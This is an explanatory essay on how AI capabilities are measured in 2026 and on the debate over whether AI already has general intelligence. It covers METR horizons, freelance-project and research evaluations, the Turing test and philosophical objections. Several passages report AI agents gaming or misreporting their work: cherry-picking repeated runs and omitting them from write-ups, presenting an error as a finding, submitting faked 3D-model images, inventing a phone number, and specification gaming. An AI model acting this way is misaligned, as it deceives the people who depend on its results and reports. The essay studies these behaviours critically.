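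Even when a request is clear, real work is messier than a test. A program can check whether new code produces the right output, but a colleague will also care whether it is readable and fits with the rest of the code. An agent can therefore pass a benchmark with working code that nobody would accept at work. METR found that agents did worse on the messier of its own tasks. In a later study, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

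The success rate also depends on which tasks people choose to delegate. OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents more high-level and long-running tasks over time. If the two-hour tasks they delegate in October are harder than those in March, the success rate understates the agents' progress. But the rate could just as well overstate progress, as OpenAI warned, if researchers have learned which tasks agents are good at and stopped delegating the others.

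These explanations have different implications for AI's general ability. If insiders are quick because they know the project, METR's comparison with a capable newcomer may be fair, and the agent mainly lacks experience of that workplace. But a person would gain that experience within months, and today's models mostly don't learn from a job in this way. Failures caused by impossible requests reveal nothing about the model. Failures on messy work are the most damaging to a claim of general intelligence, because much of paid work involves dealing with unclear goals and changing circumstances.

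An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if it is cheap and its mistakes are easy to spot. Infobae reports that in an internal survey, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024.

### Unrealistic tasks, few testers and a low bar

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin goes further than Naam and argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He calls the tasks contrived and quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real ones. A program can score every task, which leaves little room for value judgments. No task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake.

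METR accepts most of this. METR (2026) adds that developers can train on any task a program can grade, so a benchmark of such tasks will tend to overstate the models' abilities unless it is more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which METR admits is hard to achieve.

Witkin also complains that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people, many of them peers of its researchers. METR replies that its testers are skilled professionals, mostly from leading universities, but this doesn't show that the sample was large or representative. METR concedes that its times probably overstate how long an expert who knows the project would need, and that different conventions for timing people could change a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25.

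Errors like these affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. If the testers had taken twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon in the table would be double its true value, but the doubling time would be the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error varied with the length of the task. It may well vary, because METR mostly timed people on the short tasks and estimated times for the longest. Witkin's criticism is therefore a good reason not to take the 16-hour figure literally, but a much weaker reason to doubt that models have improved enormously since 2023.

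In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the excitement about Mythos Preview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar, since unreliability is the main problem with these systems. METR has no figures for 95 or 99 per cent success, and even at 80 per cent, models are not close to exhausting its tasks. Marcus also thinks that much of the recent progress came from tools around the model, such as code interpreters, and not from larger models.

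METR answers that measuring 99 per cent reliability would require a large number of very short tasks, and that a few broken ones would spoil the result. The logistic curve for Opus 4.5 puts its 99 per cent horizon at about seven seconds, but this is an extrapolation, and a few faulty tasks could change it greatly. METR expects high-reliability horizons to grow at a similar rate to the others, because the trends at 50 and 80 per cent are very similar. Opus 4.5 looked like an exception, since its 80 per cent horizon did not exceed that of some older models, but the 80 per cent horizon then rose from 27 minutes to about four hours with Mythos Preview. OpenAI's internal figures, in which reliability at short tasks seems to lag, are better evidence for Marcus's concern.

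People also fail at long tasks, but the horizon doesn't reflect this because METR discards their unsuccessful attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. If professionals completed only half of the eight-hour tasks they attempted, a model with an eight-hour horizon would be as reliable as they are at that length. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* says that the success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 already falls off with task length about as slowly as that of METR's human testers. If so, there may be no length within METR's set at which people start to outperform the model, and the usual horizon understates the model's ability compared with people's. But the testers were newcomers with limited patience and a deadline, so their failures are an uncertain guide to what people can do.

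### Different horizons for different kinds of work

Marcus also points out that the graph covers only software development. METR agrees that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. It found similar exponential trends in other areas but very different horizons, and expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If so, a model might manage two days of one kind of work but only ten minutes of another. A long software horizon is good evidence that a model can follow a plan and correct its own mistakes, which any general intelligence would need to do, but it cannot establish the breadth that most definitions of AGI require.

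Success rates vary widely by type of task, even within one research organisation. OpenAI's agents succeeded by themselves at 79 per cent of requests to monitor the training of a model, but only 35 per cent of requests to launch a training run and 25 per cent of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures of 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. Tasks in these categories may also differ in length, so the figures do not give a separate time horizon for each category.

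Horizons also depend on whether a model can write out its reasoning before it answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which Astra could not do this. Its 50 per cent horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes on a separate set of tasks, which it had nearly saturated. The researchers' earlier median forecast was that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028.

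METR's November tasks included some that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised, and that he welcomed METR's move towards more creative tasks. Developers cannot easily train models for this kind of judgment, because it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

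## Paid projects and open-ended research: work without an answer key

A client who hires a freelancer has no answer key either, but can usually tell fairly quickly whether the finished job is worth paying for. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 use this kind of judgment to evaluate AI. The best model on one matched or beat a professional in nearly half of comparisons, while the best agent on the other did so 2.5 per cent of the time.

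### Freelance projects and professional tasks

The lower figure comes from *Remote Labor Index*, for which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project has a written brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The projects include animations, building plans, product designs and simple video games. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and some took over 100.

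An agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver the finished work. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's, and the agent passes if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good. The agent's automation rate is the percentage of projects it passes. In early trials the researchers marked projects against detailed lists of requirements, but they found that work could meet the requirements and still fall short of professional standards.

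Manus, the best of the first six agents, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, and GPT-5 had 1.7 per cent. Many failures were crude. About 18 per cent of deliverables had corrupted files or similar faults, and 36 per cent were incomplete, such as an eight-second video that should have lasted eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple data graphics. They were also relatively cheap jobs, as the projects Manus completed made up only 1.2 per cent of the total value.

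The higher figure comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's result with a professional's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied just under half of these comparisons.

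The two benchmarks test different kinds of work, which explains part of the gap. Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval consists of tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Their own index includes much more design, video and 3D modelling, where an agent has to look at or listen to its work to find mistakes.

The human baselines differ too. A professional as good as the one who produced the reference work would win only about half the untied comparisons on GDPval, but would pass most projects on the Remote Labor Index, where equally good work counts as a pass. A score of 48 per cent is therefore close to human level on GDPval and well below it on the index.

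An agent is also much more likely to fail a whole project than a single task. Suppose a project has ten parts, the client rejects it if any part is bad, and an agent gets each part right 70 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the agent will deliver an acceptable project less than 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰). If it got each part right 91.5 per cent of the time, it would succeed on 41 per cent of projects. An agent can therefore score very low on whole projects while doing much of the work correctly, and a moderate improvement on the parts can raise its score steeply.

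### From 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in a year

The index's scores have risen steeply. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI, reported 16.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic published a figure of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, about twice the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The top score has doubled roughly every three months since the index began, which cannot continue for long because two more doublings would take it past 100 per cent.

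Better test setups account for some of the rise. In the July tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it was satisfied or the money ran out. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, while the other models had $50. (American export controls interrupted its run after 218 projects. It would still have scored 14.6 per cent if it had failed all the rest.)

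The Center also tried replacing the human evaluators with AI, which would be far cheaper. The AI judges ranked the AI models in roughly the right order but overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a three-dimensional model, which a judge could detect only by opening the three-dimensional model and inspecting its shape.

There is reason for caution about GDPval's more recent results. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that most reported results now come from GDPval-AA, a version graded by a language model. Model Intelligence Tracker's *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) put Fable 5 in the lead in June with 1932 points. The points work like chess ratings, so they show how a model ranks against other models but not how often an expert would prefer its work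 to a professional's.

A score of 41.3 per cent on the index does not mean that an AI can do 41.3 per cent of remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to clients or working in a team, and anything that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser. They accept that an AI with a perfect score might still be worse than people at the work they excluded. The index is better evidence of how quickly AI is improving at producing finished work than of how close it is to meeting OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to most economically valuable work.

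### Two thirds of a job

Epoch AI tested leading models on its own employees' work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Handing over a task would be safe only if a model met all of them, and every task the models attempted would have needed revision. Work like this would presumably have scored zero on the Remote Labor Index.

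The models were better at clearly defined tasks than at those that called for judgment. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to imitate, but crammed so much information into a chart that it was hard to read.

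Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Its staff now partly automate that step. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the employee standard.

### Inventing a training method

Research is harder to specify than a freelance job because nobody knows beforehand what the result should look like. Epoch's InnovationEval asks an agent to invent a way of training language models, then compares that method with one invented by people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first round. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 attempted the task without having seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU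 time and no internet access.

On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain over an existing baseline. But it made training much slower, and given the same running time, it achieved 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they were stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. Results vary randomly between runs, so the best of ten will typically be about one and a half standard deviations above the method's average, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out.

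Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of the paper's method, which it did not acknowledge. But no model matched the original method, not even Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper to read, so a shortage of ideas was not the only problem.

The comparison is unfair to the models in one respect, because SDPO is a published success and researchers also try many ideas that fail. A fairer human baseline would be what a researcher could invent with the same computing time. Many researchers would probably find no improvement either, but they would be expected to say so.

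### Two rejected papers

Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. In 2025, the company Sakana submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist system to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But developers can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances, and reviewers at AI conferences often disagree. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that repeating the review process would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers.

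In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore used judges who knew the question extremely well. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, then had researchers who had written those papers review the results. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data no longer resembles what it was trained for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further money for experiments, and full access to a computer and the web.

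The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. This work impressed the reviewers, who noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own, but they gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

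The agents mostly went wrong in deciding what to do next. The persona agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Its reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent and finished with a paper that failed their own quality check.

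The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but never fundamentally changed direction. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train models, and the weakness might disappear quickly. We can't tell this from the two papers, because both were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

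Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. The models in Epoch's test, however, made their failures look better than they were. Dishonest reporting is therefore not inevitable in such work, though the two studies used different models and instructions.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have favoured their own approach. When the researchers repeated one experiment in a different setup, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, the model failed in nearly all the same ways.

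### What $10,000 buys on the NanoGPT speedrun

Some research can be scored. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, people have cut the time it takes to train a small language model from about 45 minutes in 2024 to under two minutes. METR first measured its expenditure horizon on this contest. The horizon is the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement. It assumes that agents make quick gains and then level off, while people keep finding improvements at a steady rate. If agents stopped levelling off, the curves showing improvement against spending would never cross, and METR would take that as a sign that AI could automate this sort of research.

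METR (2026) started its six models from a record set in March 2026, and most of their spending went on experiments. METR then reran each solution more than 40 times to separate real gains from luck. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of at least $600. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made gains equal to one or two typical human contributions.

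The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of these two models' ideas good enough to adopt. GPT-5.5 studied its own timing records and found a faster way to load data, which the maintainer called the "coolest one". But most of the changes were "fiddling with knobs", meaning small adjustments to settings that would be less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly of this kind.

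The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. METR put this at $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, based on interviews with two contributors and estimates by a language model. If the true cost were $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if the cost were $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. The finding that $10,000 bought a gain of about 1.5 per cent at most is more reliable.

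Newer models may do better. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on a similar contest to train an image classifier quickly. It ranks Fable 5 first at the contest, but also first at specification gaming, which means exploiting loopholes in how a task is set.

### Open-world evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues' study is an example of a kind of test that Kapoor and colleagues named "open-world evaluations" in May 2026. These evaluations give an agent one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and they then study the record of what it did instead of relying on a single score.

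In their first case, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Making the app, a breathing exercise, was easier than the rest of the task, which included publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and dealing with the review process. The agent submitted the app after about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, but only once because of the agent's own mistake, when it lost track of where its login details were.

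The record shows details that a pass-or-fail grade would have left out. When a form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing. Without being asked, the agent also changed how it checked on Apple's review, which cut its running costs from $35 to $3 an hour.

Kapoor and colleagues use such cases to argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate ability. Benchmarks can overstate it because developers can train on any task that a program can score, and because real work is messier. METR accepts that both reasons apply to its own tasks. Benchmarks can understate ability because an agent may fail for an incidental reason, such as a web page that requires proof that the visitor is human. Benchmarks also rarely allow a large budget for each attempt, whereas Anthropic spent about $20,000 on a single experiment in which agents wrote a compiler,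 a program that translates code into instructions for a computer.

Benchmarks also usually report an average, but early warning of a new ability requires knowing the best an agent can do. Open-world evaluations are good at finding this out, but poor at showing how often an agent would succeed or which of two models is better. They are also hard to repeat, and when people can intervene, it is harder to tell how much of the success is due to the agent.

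The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, calls the same general problem an "evaluation gap". A system's results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world.

### Missing ability or missing context

Perhaps the models do badly at open-ended work because they lack part of general intelligence. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. On this view, the proofs and long programming tasks show that the models are very strong where a computer can check the answer, but are little evidence of whether they can choose a good question or recognise a dead end.

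The shadow evaluations fit this reading best, because the agents had tools, money, time and repeated criticism but used much of it badly. Fable 5 had the paper and still failed to match SDPO, which also suggests that more information is not always enough. Epoch's staff tasks show the same divide between defined and open-ended work. The "fiddling with knobs" on the speedrun looks like a lack of ambition, even though there was a score to improve.

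On another reading, agents mainly lack what an employee has, such as knowledge of the organisation, suitable tools and permission to use them. The iPhone app fits this reading, since most of the interruptions came from Apple's rules or faulty software. So does the Remote Labor Index, on which a critic and a larger budget seem to have helped. Better use of computers may also have helped. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, Astra scored 72.6 per cent on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes.

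Distrust is only partly an obstacle outside the model. A company that has to check everything an agent does will delegate less, and the agent will then look less useful than it is. But that distrust is partly justified if the agent invents phone numbers or hides its repeated runs.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixteenfold in about a year, even though no program can yet mark its projects properly. This suggests that AI is improving even at work that a program can't mark. But each project comes with a brief that says what to make, and an evaluator can usually judge the result within 20 minutes. An agent given only a research question has to decide for itself what would count as an answer. The results on paid projects and open-ended research are easiest to reconcile if the remaining weakness is mostly in that kind of decision, and not in all work that lacks an answer key.

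Most well-educated adults could not write a publishable machine learning paper in six days, so a rejection mainly counts against a claim to expert-level general intelligence. But the agents in the shadow evaluations also ignored a page limit and misjudged how much time they had, ordinary failings that an employer would notice in any trainee.

There is less evidence on whether the gap is closing. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is rapid progress, but the task was to make a training script run faster, which can be measured by timing the script, and people were making many of the decisions.

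Most tests of open-ended research so far have measured models at only one point in time. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 are all older than Fable 5.2, so their failures are weak evidence about the best models of December. In November, five models still fell short of the target on FrontierML, a set of 25 research challenges in which agents have 12 hours to design their own experiments and measures of success, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026). Researchers would have to repeat the same kind of test on successive models to show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Kirgis and colleagues plan to do this, starting with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

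## The 2026 argument that general intelligence is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argue that it does. All four are academics at the University of California San Diego, and their fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning. We credit people with general intelligence without requiring them to publish machine learning papers, and the four think we should apply the same standard to machines. If they are right, general intelligence is already in plain view and many people have not recognised it.

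### An argument from behaviour

Their starting point is a common definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes many of the key passages, and Erika Johnson summarised the comment for the university. In outline, the argument has four premises:

1. General intelligence means doing well at many kinds of mental task. It does not require being perfect, mastering every field, thinking the way humans do or outperforming them.
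2. We conclude that other people have general intelligence because it best explains what they say and do. We do not look inside their heads, and no single test is decisive.
3. We should judge machines by the same standard.
4. Current language models do well enough, at enough kinds of task, to meet that standard.

If all four are true, current language models have general intelligence.

The first premise is the easiest to accept, since no physicist knows all of physics and no human can control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. But the definition behind it is ambiguous, because "a human" could mean one ordinary person or anybody at all. On the wider reading, no person would have general intelligence, because nobody can do almost everything that some human somewhere can do. Chen plainly intends the narrower reading: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current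 LLMs [large language models] do too." An ordinary adult can't win an olympiad medal, but can learn a new job and still know how to do it next month. A model might therefore beat this adult at most written tasks and still lack an ability that nearly every adult has. Whether that model would count as generally intelligent depends on how much it can lack and still meet the definition's "almost all".

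For the fourth premise, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. At the Turing-test level, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins olympiad gold medals, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February they claimed only that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and added that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

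### A Turing test with three players

In the game Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a human and a machine, then decides which is human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first solid evidence of a machine passing. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the Nature comment.) The study recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for finding research participants. In each round, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

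| System | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to play a character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 21% |

A machine that nobody could tell from a human would score 50 per cent. GPT-4.5's 73 per cent means that interrogators noticed a difference but mistook the model's manner for the human's. It had been prompted to act as an introverted 19-year-old who is into internet culture, uses some slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. With the basic prompt, interrogators picked it as the human half as often.

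It is therefore doubtful that the test measured intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human, so the model did well by hiding that it knew far more than any student. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a machine seems. They argue that simple tricks cannot fully explain the result, because the model had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. But interrogators also misjudge real people. In an earlier version, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each interrogator talked to only one partner, and real people were judged to be human just 67 per cent of the time.

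The 73 per cent result is good evidence that a model can hold a convincing short conversation, which is about all the first tier requires. Chen and colleagues need evidence from the higher tiers for the rest of their case.

### The superhuman tier, nine months later

By the end of November 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the local smoothing conjecture and VP ≠ VNP. Very few mathematicians have proved a result this important, so AI has reached the third tier in mathematics, at least when it works with people. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) cautions that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and must interpret the results.

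The evidence for the third tier is thinner outside mathematics. VentureBeat lists a candidate framework for combining gravity with quantum theory among the month's other results. Physicists will need time, and perhaps experiments, to judge whether it describes nature, because a program can't check this as it can check a proof.

The new results also suggest that an AI can reach one tier without having all the abilities in the tiers below it. A person who can prove a famous conjecture can nearly always manage their time on a six-day project too. AI agents have reached the top tier in one field, but on open-ended work they still fall short in practical reasoning, which belongs to the expert tier.

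This is a problem for the third premise. When a stranger solves a hard problem, we infer a lot about what else they could do, because human abilities tend to go together. The same feat by a model supports a narrower conclusion, so we may reasonably judge the same behaviour differently without being prejudiced against machines. Chen and colleagues can reply that they infer breadth from models' success in many different fields, not from one feat. This is a good reply, but only for the fields in which models have been tested.

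### Parrots, oracles and chess masters

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections in their comment. One is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only recombine patterns from their training text and so must fail at truly new problems. In February, one participant in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, argued that models can fill in the gaps between examples they have seen but cannot go beyond them, and saw no reason to expect original proofs. Models produced many such proofs within the year, which counts against the objection. Another participant had already warned that the distinction between filling gaps and going beyond the examples is hard to apply, because in a space with very many dimensions almost any new input lies outside the examples.

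A second common objection is that children learn a concept from a few examples, while models need an enormous amount of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. The two are equally skilled at chess, but by François Chollet's definition of intelligence, the faster learner is more intelligent. The reply will persuade only people who already judge intelligence by what someone can do rather than by how they came to do it. Chen and colleagues could now give the better answer that the best models learn ARC's unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people do.

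Critics also object that models have no goals of their own and act only when someone gives them a task. Chen and colleagues compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which we would call intelligent if it always answered correctly, even if it never spoke first. Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, thought this argument was much too hasty. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system has to form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. A participant at Leiter Reports added that nobody has specified the task in an open-ended situation, so if a person has to choose it, the generality belongs to the person.

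This objection has held up better, partly because it leads to a testable prediction. Agents doing open-ended research were given a question but had to set their own subgoals, and they went wrong in setting them. But companies have a good reason not to build models that set their own larger goals, because customers want predictable products, so the lack of such goals may be partly a design choice.

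Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models have no body by pointing to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They regard the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, noted that this is hard to reconcile with their definition, which is based on the tasks that humans can do, including some that involve moving around. Chen and colleagues could leave out physical work, as Morris and colleagues did, but that choice about what to measure would not show that bodies are irrelevant to intelligence.

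Finally, models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods with confidence. Chen and colleagues reply that humans have false memories and biases too. A better comparison might be with a philosophy professor, who makes mistakes but can usually tell you roughly where their knowledge runs out. Models have improved at this. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra hallucinated in 4.2 per cent of cases on OpenAI's internal tests, against 12.2 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Artificial Analysis' testing, the rate fell from 92 to 51 per cent. Both sets of tests show improvement, but the rates that remain are very different.

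### Fool's gold and fake fruit

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) rejects this approach in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He imagines a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and then announces that he has found gold, though fool's gold would pass the same test. Feser argues that Chen and colleagues likewise assume what they set out to prove, because they define general intelligence so broadly that a mere imitation would qualify. For Feser, intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. He says skill at mathematics or science normally follows from intelligence but is not the same thing.

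He also argues that a computer can only produce an imitation. We know that a stage magician's trick isn't magic, however good it is, because it uses ordinary methods such as sleight of hand. Drawing on the philosopher John Searle, he says that computers respond to the physical form of symbols, not to their meaning. More training data makes the imitation more convincing without adding understanding.

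Feser has a point about the definition, but his comparison with magic has much the same flaw. We can dismiss the card trick because everyone agrees that real magic would need supernatural means, but people don't agree about what intelligence needs. Brain cells also respond to electrical and chemical signals, not to meanings. Feser therefore needs a separate argument that human thought involves something more, and he refers readers to his book for one. A commenter on his blog asked whether he thinks there is anything specific that computers will never do. Unless there is, no test result could count for or against his view.

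Tim Maudlin, also a philosopher, makes a related objection at Daily Nous. He asks readers to imagine a gigantic table that lists a sensible reply to everything anyone could type. It would behave just like an intelligent system, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, because even one that covered only messages of 100 letters and spaces would need about 10¹⁴³ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin knows this and says his point is about concepts. He adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers and be much smaller than the table, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

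His defence of the double standard is more convincing. We can recognise real fruit in a grocery shop at a glance, but a glance is not enough if we know that people have been making realistic fakes. Similarly, the source of an answer matters. We know from our own case how human brains arrive at answers, but developers train models on an enormous amount of human writing, so imitation is a serious alternative explanation for anything humanlike that a model writes.

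If so, the useful evidence is output that imitation would be unlikely to produce. An imitator would manage friendly small talk nearly as often as an intelligent system, so small talk barely helps to tell them apart, but it would almost never prove a conjecture that everyone it could imitate had failed to prove. By this reasoning, the proofs of 2026 supported the case made by Chen and colleagues far more than the Turing test did. Maudlin would still not be satisfied, because he thinks that no output can settle the matter alone.

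In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) thinks that only the human mind is a black box, whereas Chen and colleagues treat both people and machines as black boxes and compare their outputs. Nobody fully knows how the mind works, and we have no explanation for what people do that rivals general intelligence. We do have one for language models, because engineers built them to predict the next token. Vannacci would accept AGI only on evidence of behaviour that this mechanism cannot fully explain.

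No computer could meet that condition, because whatever a computer does follows from its mechanism. If neuroscientists explained the brain completely, the same reasoning would imply that people had no intelligence either. A mechanical explanation doesn't rule out intelligence. A calculator's circuits fully explain why it displays 57, and it is still true that it added 23 and 34. Saying that a model predicts tokens also explains little, since that description applies equally to a model writing a valid proof and one writing an invalid proof. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the comment, says that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

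Research on what happens inside the models may be more helpful. A participant at Leiter Reports points to studies that found recognisable algorithms in the models and signs that they plan before producing a sentence. These findings are closer to what Maudlin asks for, which is evidence that a system reaches its answers in something like the way we do.

### From general intelligence to AGI

P. D. Magnus, a philosopher of science, is more troubled by the question of whether AI has general intelligence than by Chen and colleagues' answer. His *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so that AI can have it in one sense and lack it in another. He also points out that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The terms mean nearly the same thing literally, but many people use "AGI" interchangeably with "superintelligence", and it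 makes them think of science-fiction characters like Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. Chen and colleagues carefully separate general intelligence from superintelligence, but many people who hear that AGI has arrived will not make that distinction.

The term had a demanding meaning from the beginning. In his 1997 paper, Mark Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" for systems that could be used in practically any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The four premises imply much less, since a system could be versatile enough to satisfy them and still be too unreliable to run a warehouse. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, praises the Nature comment and accepts its conclusion, but adds the adjectives "jagged" and "operational", which make the claim easier to defend and much less dramatic.

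### "Welcome to the AGI era"

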